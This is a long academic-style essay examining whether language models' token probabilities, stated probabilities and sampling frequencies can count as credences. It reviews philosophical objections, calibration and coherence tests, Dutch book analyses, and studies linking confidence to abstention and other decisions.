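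They favor using an internal probability because the model already computes it and the same method works for any proposition. They also find it natural that a stronger belief should make "yes" more probable, other things being equal. This last claim is an assumption, and the biased coin argument below is an objection to it.

The formula does not guarantee coherent credences. The credence in not-p comes from a separate question, so a model could have a credence of 0.80 in p and 0.40 in not-p. Hofweber and colleagues accept this and hold that such a model has credences but is irrational, much as a person can be.

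They also think that many models have no beliefs for the formula to measure. A belief, unlike an imagining, is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text work properly if they help predict it, even if the states are false, so such a model does not generally have beliefs. Further training that rewards truthfulness can change what the states are for, and perhaps so can a camera that connects the model to its surroundings, or training text that people selected for being true. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, likewise limit their positive case to "suitably trained" models, which in their experiments learned from specially designed synthetic texts.

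### Three bridge principles

Keeling and Street arrive at almost the same formula and reject it. They try three candidates for a "bridge principle", a rule for inferring a model's credence in a proposition X from its output probabilities. Let s be a prompt that asks the model to affirm or deny X.

The simple principle uses one token:

cr(X) = P("Yes" | s)

In the *Fight Club* example, this gives 0.60. But the model can also affirm X with "sure" or "absolutely", and nothing justifies counting only one affirmative word.

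The additive principle therefore sums over all of them:

cr(X) = Σ P(t | s), summed over every token t that affirms X

The example now gives 0.72. This principle fails because models also give some probability to tokens unrelated to the question, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke", so the totals for affirming and denying X add up to less than 1 (0.90 in this case).

The normalized principle divides by the total for both kinds of reply:

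cr(X) = Σ P(affirming tokens | s) / [Σ P(affirming tokens | s) + Σ P(denying tokens | s)]

This gives 0.80, as Hofweber's definition does. "Triangle" is left out because it expresses no attitude to X, but "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely" do express one, so they can't be left out for the same reason. Suppose they are included, and "yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%. The 12% is the chance that the model uses the word "probably", which itself indicates a degree of confidence. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine that chance with that degree of confidence.

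One objection to any principle that treats token probabilities as credences is that the probabilities can change with the wording of a question. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing, yet a model can give different probabilities after each. According to this objection, choosing one wording as the true measure of the model's credence would be arbitrary.

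### How much the objections matter in practice

All three principles are exact equalities, so any nonzero probability on "Basingstoke" refutes the additive one. Few scientific measurements would pass such a strict test. If we instead ask how far a score could be from the credence it is supposed to measure, some of the objections matter much more than others.

Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative words deals with the first problem. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) sums the probabilities of the different tokens for "yes" and for "no" and ignores all other tokens. Leaving out a synonym lowers the sum by at most that synonym's probability.

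Stray tokens usually matter little too. If affirmative replies have a total probability of 0.72 and stray ones have 0.01, dividing by the remaining 0.99 raises the score by only 0.007. But the stray share can be much larger. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about drawing a marble from a bag of two colours. The two colour words together received 30% to 54% of the probability in eight base models, and 54% to 100% in their instruction-tuned versions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that, on yes/no questions, Qwen3 4B failed to follow the answer format in as many as 96% of cases until the researchers constrained its output.

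As with option letters, dividing by the total probability of the relevant words hides how small that total is. Lovering and colleagues therefore report the total alongside the scores, and suggest that comparisons between the words start to be meaningful when it is above about 0.75.

We can limit the error that hedges introduce. Suppose the unassigned 0.10 in the *Fight Club* example all belongs to "probably". If "probably" counts as anything from a full denial to a full affirmation, the credence is between 0.72 and 0.82, a range that includes the normalized score of 0.80. The range is never wider than the probability of the hedges, so how one counts hedges makes little difference when a model rarely uses them.

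Excluding hedges matters a great deal when a model hedges often. If "probably" has a probability of 0.90, "yes" 0.06 and "no" 0.04, the normalized score for "yes" is 0.60. Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges so that they can ask whether a model's hedging matches its credence, which would be impossible if hedges helped to define the credence. That is a sensible reason, but the score in this example ignores nine replies out of ten.

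One could instead convert hedges to numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis of the values people attach to 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each hedge a distribution of perceived confidence, estimated by a group of language models. If "probably" stands for 0.7, the weighted average in the last example is 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.7 = 0.69.

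However, this average treats every plain "yes" as complete certainty. Someone who is 90% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club* will normally just say "yes", as will someone who is 99.9% sure. Even a perfect dictionary of hedges would not recover this difference, so part of the objection about two scales still holds.

Rewording is harder to assess because people are sensitive to wording too, so if that sensitivity ruled out credences, people would have none either. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that human probability judgements also break the laws of probability and depend on how researchers elicit them. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts how a speaker gave much the same answer to an audience member who objected to the word "beliefs" for language models.

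The comparison with people justifies accepting modest variation, which a researcher can average out. It is a weaker justification when the variation is large. For GPT-4o's answer about the frog called Kiki, P(True) ranged from 0.38 to at least 0.99 across ten versions of an instruction. The average is about 0.90, a value that none of the ten versions produced. For answers like this one, it is doubtful that the scores are noisy measurements of a single quantity.

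The objections affect different readouts:

| Objection | Readouts it affects | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Other affirmative words | P(True) read from one token; the same problem affects sequence probability and length-normalized likelihood as surface-form competition | Little, once the probabilities of all wordings are added |
| Stray tokens | P(True) and option-letter probability, mainly when undivided | A reason for distrust when the permitted replies have a low total |
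| Hedges | P(True) and answer-class probability | The whole objection for models that hedge often; otherwise an error no larger than the hedges' probability |
| Rewording | All of them, because each depends on the text in the prompt | Doubt about answers whose scores vary widely |

Keeling and Street also discuss temperature, in connection with credences estimated from repeated sampling. If a model has credences, its weights presumably fix them, but the user chooses the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using the training temperature, usually 1, because that choice is not arbitrary. But the usual remedy for overconfidence is to raise the temperature, so an overconfident model's scores are better calibrated at a higher temperature than the one with the best claim to be the model's own.

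### The argument from the biased coin

None of these objections disputes that a stronger belief makes the matching reply more probable. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues that there is no good reason to expect this, using the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

Their first premise is that training on text teaches a model to estimate how often people write each continuation. If people complete sentences such as "The coin landed on" with "heads" 80% of the time, perhaps out of habit, a perfect model of text gives "heads" a probability of 0.80. The frequency of words can differ from the frequency of events. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

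The second premise is about predicting a response, where the model has to give one answer and gets credit if it is right. The model is right most often if it always gives the more likely answer, so when heads is more likely, the best probability for "heads" is 1. A model that imitates sensible forecasters will also always write "heads", even without rewards, because each of them would write that.

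The third premise is that the model would assign the right probability to an unseen toss only if its own estimate were 0.60 and it wrote "heads" with exactly that frequency. If the goal is to be right as often as possible, even a perfect estimate gives no reason to meet the second condition.

Wagner and Abend conclude that one should ask the model to state the probability, which they call second-order prediction. The most accurate reply is then "0.6", so the pressure towards accuracy that pushed the probability of "heads" to 1 now favours the correct number. They accept that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but they regard this as a shortcoming of the models that better reasoning and training can fix, whereas correcting the probability of "heads" would require changing the training data or the loss.

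On this view, much of the literature on overconfidence rests on a category error. Suppose one model answers a question about an economist's birthday with "March 22, 1958", and another gives the same date but adds that it is not sure. If neither has a better candidate, both should give this date every time. The date's probability then shows what the model's best answer is, not how likely that answer is to be right.

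In practice, training with rewards does not push probabilities all the way to 1, because developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained distribution. The standard form of this penalty has a simple solution. Let β be the strength of the penalty, and let a correct prediction earn a reward of 1. The expected rewards for "heads" and "tails" are 0.6 and 0.4, and training that reaches the optimum multiplies the original odds of "heads" by

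exp[(0.6 − 0.4) / β]

The original probability of "heads" was 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. The final probability is 0.83 if β is 1 and 0.97 if β is 0.1, and neither matches the coin's 0.60 probability of landing heads. The final probability depends on writers' habits, the coin's bias and the developer's choice of β.

The same formula gives a final probability of 0.995 for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, with the same original odds and a β of 0.1. The more biased coin still gets the higher score, so the scores can rank the coins correctly even though both are far too high. Wagner and Abend give good reasons to distrust the level of a score, but weaker reasons to distrust the ranking.

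Their argument applies to sequence probability, length-normalized likelihood, option-letter probability and answer-class probability, all of which depend on which answer the model would give. It also applies to P(True) and to Hofweber's definition. To be right as often as possible, a model asked whether the coin will land heads should answer "yes" every time, even if its credence is only 0.6. Consistent with this, most models in the commonsense study gave yes/no probabilities close to 0 or 1. The argument does not apply to P(IK), because Wagner and Abend make an exception for estimators trained specifically to output probabilities.

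### Text as a record of correct answers

The best reply to this argument starts from Wagner and Abend's own observation that word frequencies would equal event frequencies if every text faithfully reported what happened. Exam questions printed with their answers come close to meeting this condition, although text about coins and bananas does not.

Training on text pushes an answer's probability towards the frequency with which it appears in similar texts. If the answers in those texts are correct, this frequency matches how often the answer is correct, so a model that only predicts text can still be calibrated. This would explain why base models did well with lettered options and with answer-class probabilities. Wagner and Abend say the calibration literature generally finds that language models are poorly calibrated. They include Kadavath's study in that literature, although the largest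 base models in the study did well.

The reply works only where writers mostly record the right answer, and it does not cover what happens to a model after pretraining. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, read option-letter probabilities from instruction-tuned models and found that those of Google's Gemma models were particularly overconfident. They corrected this with a fitted temperature. They also trained the models on 261,561 decisions, many of which had a probability distribution as the target instead of a single right answer. The training used cross-entropy, an ordinary prediction loss that is lowest when the output matches the target distribution. A letter's probability can therefore estimate the probability of an event if the model is trained to make it do so.

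Prompts that include numbers are a harder test, because the right probability follows from simple arithmetic. For a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, Lovering and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct value was 50.2%. They had prompted the chat models to match the numbers, so a request for a best guess cannot explain this result, but a strong tendency to predict the likelier outcome could.

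Other models made errors that no sensible forecaster would make. GPT-4o mini often chose the colour that came first, and Llama 3.1 8B often chose the one that came second, regardless of the numbers. With 17 red marbles and 99 blue ones, choosing red because it comes first would be right only 15% of the time. Good prediction therefore cannot fully explain the extreme probabilities, and some of the errors that Wagner and Abend attribute to confusing two tasks are mistakes under either task.

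The reply is also hard to combine with the positive case. Calibration is best in base models, which on Hofweber's account generally have no beliefs. On that account, the models that do have beliefs are those trained further for truthfulness, but further training tends to pull output probabilities away from the chance of being right. Anyone using both arguments therefore needs a model that training for truthfulness has changed without making its scores more extreme. Training on probability targets might produce one.

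Calibration alone does not make a score a credence. A table of past rainfall is calibrated if the climate is stable, but nobody attributes beliefs to it.

### Whether a stated probability does better

A number the model writes out is itself a string of sampled tokens. Keeling and Street object that such a report cannot directly reveal a credence, because it is only one of several reports the model might have produced, each with its own probability. Sampling many reports can reduce this problem. Keeling and Street also note that models learn to imitate human language, so a model might write "95%" because people do so in similar places. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) cautiously treats the printed probability and the token probabilities as two separate kinds of observation.

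There is also a philosophical difficulty, because a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France is not a belief that there is a 99% chance of this, as Hofweber and colleagues point out. Similarly, a 0.6 chance that a coin will land heads is a fact about the coin, and a model could be more or less confident of that fact. Reading the 0.6 as the strength of the model's own belief that the coin will land heads is a further step.

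That step is easy if a credence is a thought about how probable the evidence makes something, but philosophers disagree about whether it is. For example, a patient might have a test result in a language they cannot read, and know that it either nearly proves or nearly rules out a disease. Their credence in having the disease might be about 0.5, even though they think the probability on the evidence is close to either 0 or 1. Lennertz's *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* defends the view against such cases. If the view is wrong, an honest answer to "How probable is it?" can differ from the speaker's credence, whether the speaker is a person or a model.

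### Inner states and summaries of choices

Whether token probabilities can be read as credences depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street distinguish two traditions. Mentalists hold that a credence is a real state of mind that, together with the agent's desires, causes behaviour, while behaviourists treat it as a summary of the agent's choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, we can describe the agent as maximizing expected utility with one particular set of credences. One axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

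Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean them in the mentalist sense. These researchers say they want honest models and insight into how models process questions, and they rely on stated confidence and output probabilities instead of patterns of choice.

On the mentalist view, a readout must vary with the state that causes the model's behaviour, and predicting correctness well is not enough. The probability of "yes" after "Is it the case that p?" exists only when that question is in the prompt, so it cannot be what leads the model to act on p when nobody asks. It could at most be one effect of the credence, in which case Hofweber's formula would measure the credence rather than define it.

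Probes that predict truth from hidden states offer some support for an inner state, but Keeling and Street consider the evidence inconclusive. A probe would also succeed if it detected a desire that happened to correlate with truth. Also, a state that represents something as true need not come in degrees the way a credence does.

On the choice-based view, a readout has to predict what the model will do. Suppose a bet wins r points if an event happens and loses one point if it does not. An agent that cares only about its expected points should take the bet when its credence in the event is above 1/(r + 1). If such an agent accepts the bet at r = 4 and refuses it at r = 2, its credence is between 0.20 and 0.33, a range calculated without using any token probability.

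Smolin and Wilder developed a version of this approach that allows for noise. They use a model's decisions and probability judgements to estimate one hidden number for each case, then check whether that number predicts the model's other responses. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the full estimate's predictive performance, which gives some support to asking models for a probability directly. They add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

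The two views treat lying differently. Suppose a model has learned to deny p but still bets on p. Its probability of "yes" is low, so Hofweber's formula gives a low credence in p. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call what they measure "revealed belief". A mentalist would say that the formula measures the wrong thing, and would look for the state underlying both the denial and the bets. Someone who holds the choice-based view would take the bets into account and treat the denial as one more choice to explain.

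## Tests of coherence and behaviour

Calibration cannot show that a score is a credence, because some calibrated scores could not be anyone's degrees of belief. A constant score equal to a model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated. The earlier model, which gives every answer 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, has such a score, but it would also give 0.7 to each of two mutually exclusive answers. Calibration also depends on the choice of questions. If half the questions are about geography, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half are about history, where it is right 50%, its scores are calibrated overall but wrong by 0.2 on each subject.

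Researchers have therefore tested whether a model's scores for related claims fit together, and whether they match what the model does.

### Four conditions on credences

| Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| If exactly one of several answers is right, their credences add up to 1 | 0.7 that *Fight Club* came out in 1999 and 0.6 that it came out in 1998 |
| Product rule: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.9 that Fincher directed the film, 0.5 that he was born in Denver if he did, and 0.7 that both are true |
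| A claim is no more credible than anything it entails | 0.6 that Fincher was born in Denver and 0.5 that he was born in the United States |
| Rewording a claim changes nothing | 0.9 for "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and 0.6 for "The director of *Fight Club* was Fincher" |

The first three conditions follow from the laws of probability. The last holds because a credence applies to a proposition, whichever sentence expresses it. A constant score of 0.7 breaks the first two conditions but satisfies the others, so a useless score can pass some coherence tests.

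Anyone who bets on incoherent credences can lose money whatever happens, through a set of bets that philosophers call a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. If these probabilities are the prices of bets that pay 1, a trader can buy a third of a bet on each small range for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a bet on the combined range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps 0.011.

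The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but coherence does not require accuracy. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

### Standards for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether a pattern in a model's hidden states works like a belief:

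- Accuracy: the pattern mostly matches the truth on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it obeys the laws of probability, covers combinations of claims and survives rewording.
- Uniformity: the same rule for decoding it works across subjects.
- Use: the model draws on it, in the way one draws on a belief, when it computes its output.

All four conditions in the table belong to coherence. Calibration and AUROC measure accuracy, and neither kind of test covers use.

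Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single standard is enough to identify belief in a language model. They had earlier tested probes that other researchers selected for accuracy alone. On one set of common facts, adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is too weak because many things other than belief have it. For example, the sentences true in some other possible world are perfectly coherent.

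### Credence and the frequency of an answer

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, turned the four conditions into tests. They distinguish a model's credence that an answer is right from how often the model gives that answer when sampled. They call the assumption that the two are equal "sampling faithfulness". Methods that treat agreement among samples as confidence usually make this assumption without stating it.

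It is a strong assumption that the frequency with which a model gives an answer equals its credence in that answer. A model might have a credence of 0.6 in its best answer and still give that answer every time, which is a frequency of 1. The frequency also changes with temperature, so it cannot equal a fixed credence at every temperature. Matta and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5.

Their main tests used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model. They sampled 16 responses to each question and had a language model group those with the same answer. They compared three scores: P(True) divided by the total probability of "True" and "False", the share of samples that give the same answer, and a probability the model states in words. The calibration error in the table is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

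| Measure | P(True) | Agreement among samples | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum over rival answers from 1 | 4.132 | 0 | 5.055 |
| Average departure from the product rule | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.060 |
| Calibration error | 0.700 | 0.251 | 0.778 |
| AUROC | 0.596 | 0.825 | 0.559 |

The P(True) scores for rival answers typically added up to about 5 instead of 1, as would happen if six different answers to one question each scored 0.85. The true excess may be larger, because answers missing from the 16 samples could only add to the sum. Grouping errors may explain some of the excess, since an answer's score is counted twice if the grouping model splits that answer in two, but they are unlikely to explain a total of 5. For this model and these questions, P(True) scores cannot be coherent credences.

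Agreement among samples gets a perfect result on the first test only because shares of a total always add up to 1. Similarly, the stated probability does well on the product rule only because most of its values are close to 1, and the product of two such values is also close to 1.

### How much the entailment failures show

Matta and colleagues tested the entailment condition with two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where this painter was born?" They compared the model's highest confidence on the whole question with its highest confidence on the second step alone, after giving it the correct answer to the first. They argue that anyone who can answer the whole question can answer the second step, so confidence in the second step should be at least as high. Agreement among samples violated this condition on 31% of questions.

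However, a coherent model can fail this test if it is wrong about the first step. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the painter having been born in France, and so answers "Paris" with a confidence of 0.9. The painter was born in Kazakhstan. Given the correct country, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to Astana and 0.3 to Almaty. The test counts the fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 as a violation, but the two answers concern different countries and neither entails the other. The product-rule test has the same problem, because it multiplies by the model's confidence in the correct first step even when the model's answer to the whole question relies on a different one.

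Sampling noise also produces apparent violations. If a model gives its top answer 80% of the time in both versions of a question, 16 samples of each will show a higher share for the whole question about 41% of the time. Matta and colleagues report that many drops in confidence were substantial, so noise is unlikely to explain all of them. The 31% figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often Qwen's answer frequencies were incoherent in this way. Five other models had violation rates between 14% and 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points.

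The rewording test avoids the problem with two-step questions. Paraphrasing a question changed agreement among samples by 0.163 on average. Asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 but hardly improved its coherence, as the effect of rewording only fell from 0.498 to 0.488.

A failed test is evidence that either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the score doesn't measure them, or both. Matta and colleagues suggest using the rewording test to help distinguish these explanations. If rewording doesn't affect a score but the score still breaks the laws of probability, incoherent beliefs are the more likely explanation.

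### Why P(True) ranks answers poorly here

P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.596 in this study, although it beat both likelihood scores when Gekhman and colleagues ranked candidate answers to the same question. The main reason is probably that Matta and colleagues pooled the answers to all the questions. For example, P(True) might be 0.94 for a right answer and 0.90 for a wrong one on one question, and 0.99 and 0.97 on another. It ranks the answers to each question perfectly, but in the pooled set the right answer to the first question scores below the wrong answer to the second, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. When nearly all scores are close to 1, a small difference between questions can outweigh the difference between right and wrong answers.

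Agreement among samples has an advantage on pooled questions because it can vary widely from one question to another. A model may give the same answer in 15 of 16 samples when it has learned that answer, but give no single answer more than three times when it is guessing.

The two studies also used different sets of candidate answers. Sixteen samples at a temperature of 0.5 contain mostly answers the model favours, so the wrong ones are hard for it to reject. The 1,000 samples in the other study also included many unlikely answers. Because the models and prompts differed as well, the two studies do not show how much each factor contributes.

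### A claim and its negation

P(True) can also be too low. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether the label of a text was X and, separately, whether it was not X. They measured the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Over 480 such pairs of questions, the sum of the two results differed from 1 by an average of 0.293. The sum was usually below 1, averaging 0.74, and in 196 pairs "no" was more probable than "yes" for both questions.

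The scores were also too low when the question named the two other possible labels instead of using "not", so that word was not the only cause. The violations did not shrink where the model was more confident. Probabilities that Qwen stated in words were off by 0.122, and those of the decision model Jev by 0.064. These results also show why calibration on one form of a question is not enough, since a program that acts on the probability of "yes" could reject both a claim and its negation.

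According to the definition in *Are language models rational?*, Qwen has incoherent credences. Alternatively, its credences could be coherent and its answers biased towards "no". A researcher could remove the conflict by averaging the two forms. If "yes" has a probability of 0.4 for X and 0.3 for not-X, averaging 0.4 and 1 − 0.3 gives X a score of 0.55 and not-X a score of 0.45. But scores calculated this way always sum to 1, so passing the negation test would not be evidence that they measure a belief.

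### Responses to new evidence

Credences should also change sensibly when new evidence arrives. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this by adding different kinds of evidence to questions for two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Good evidence raised token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among samples. Irrelevant passages should have changed nothing, but they lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on science questions from 0.851 to 0.714. The measures responded differently when the evidence gave the right answer but based it on a guess or a vague memory. Token probability and agreement rose slightly, while stated confidence showed no significant change.

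Two beliefs can have the same strength and still respond differently to a challenge. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. They trained probes to estimate the probability of a claim, both on its own and given other claims that the model does not reject. They define a belief's stability as the share of those claims that leave its probability above a threshold when taken as given.

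In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved further on average than more stable ones with similar probabilities when a user repeatedly challenged them. A single probability therefore leaves out part of what we want to know about a belief. This difference in stability does not make the model incoherent. A person can have a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads because they know it is fair, or because they know nothing about it, and a few tosses should change the credence much only in the second case.

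### One number behind many responses

Smolin and Wilder treat a model's credence as a hidden number to be inferred from many responses. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models decided whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, judged whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average outcome.

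Each case came with 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability and two asked for a graded judgement, such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. Of these, four gave a probability above which the model should act, four offered bets, four specified the penalties for different mistakes, and the last gave no such information.

The statistical model assigns each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1. It assumes that a stated probability varies randomly around z, and that the chance of a decision rises with z:

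log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

Here a and b are fitted separately for each decision prompt, and b must be positive. The model's effective threshold is the value of z at which it is equally likely to act or not. For example, with a threshold of 0.2 and b = 4, the probability of acting is 0.90 when z is 0.3 and 0.04 when z is 0.1.

Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also worked well for the strongest models when the researchers fitted the formula on two domains and tested it on the third. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

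Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to how a decision was presented. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of costs. Such a model could still have an orderly degree of belief, even though it does not convert that belief into a consistent probability.

This approach treats every readout as a noisy measurement of z. A score can measure z well even if its level is wrong, as long as it puts the cases in the same order as z. The level of z is itself partly conventional, because Smolin and Wilder set its scale by assuming that stated probabilities are right on average. They used only sampled responses, so they did not test how well P(True) or any other logit readout measures z.

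They also found that z can change as a model reasons. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case and then sampled five probabilities after each piece. About half the variation within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A credence may therefore be a property of the model's weights and the text in its context together, rather than of the weights alone.

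### Do token probabilities predict choices?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared a logit-based confidence score with a model's choice to answer or abstain. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four numbered options and recorded the probability of the number it chose. This is an option-letter probability with digits instead of letters. They calibrated these scores with a temperature they had already fitted on other questions. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

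GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and did so more often when its earlier score was low. A 0.1 increase in the score lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The score predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or its topic and wording did. It still left most of the variation unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means no predictive value. The three other models in the main analysis gave similar results.

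In all four models, stated confidence also helped predict abstention after the researchers controlled for token probability, even though it was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The two scores correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. If a model's credence is whatever guides its choice to answer or abstain, token probability captures only part of it.

In another test, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold. If GPT-4o's score were its credence and it followed the instruction, it would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80% when its score was 0.80. At that score, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was 46%. The model may be more cautious than the instruction requires, or its score may be higher than the confidence it acts on. It is not possible to tell which from the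 model's choices alone.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B affect its choice to answer or abstain. They took the average difference between its states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model responded to new questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. This shows that the states affect the choice. It is weaker evidence that they represent confidence, because the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The shift may partly have made the model more likely to answer regardless of its confidence.

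*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that does not require knowing the model's preferences. If a reported probability reflects all the information the model has about an outcome, also knowing the model's decision should not improve predictions of that outcome. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients and recommends treatment for half of them. If 20 of those 50 have the disease, compared with 10 of the other 50, the model's decisions used information that its reported probabilities left out.

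A model that reported random numbers and made random decisions would meet this condition, so Yamin and colleagues also require decisions to shift systematically as the reported probability rises. In four medical settings, models' stated probabilities imperfectly summarised what their decisions revealed, but the gaps were small for the strongest models. The test works with any method of obtaining a probability, so researchers could also apply it to P(True).

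### Predictive success and inner states

A number that predicts a model's behaviour may not correspond to anything inside the model. Smolin and Wilder prompted the models to reason before responding, so a model could have made a new estimate each time from the patient's age and medical history. A single z could then fit all 16 responses even if no lasting state had caused them.

One reply is that this kind of predictability is all that having a belief requires. Smolin and Wilder describe the interpretationist view, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. We attribute beliefs to other people in much this way, without looking at their brains. Because the predictions also succeed in new domains and when decisions are presented in new ways, z is less likely to be merely a summary of the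 responses used to fit it.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this method works for people but doubt that it can find stable beliefs in language models. A model cannot receive the money it wins in a bet, and might not care about it. In their view, its behaviour is also too limited to reveal much, whereas researchers can examine its hidden states directly. The best models in 2026 make consistent decisions, which weakens the point about limited behaviour. However, this consistency does not meet the standard of use, which requires a state that the model uses to produce its output.

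Kumaran and colleagues provide some evidence of such a state. A linear probe on Gemma's hidden states just before it answered explained 58% of the variation in its option probabilities and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. Adding either score to the hidden states barely improved predictions of the other. The researchers conclude that both scores are incomplete readouts of a richer internal state. That state predicted only modestly whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.59), but a belief can guide a choice even when it is wrong.
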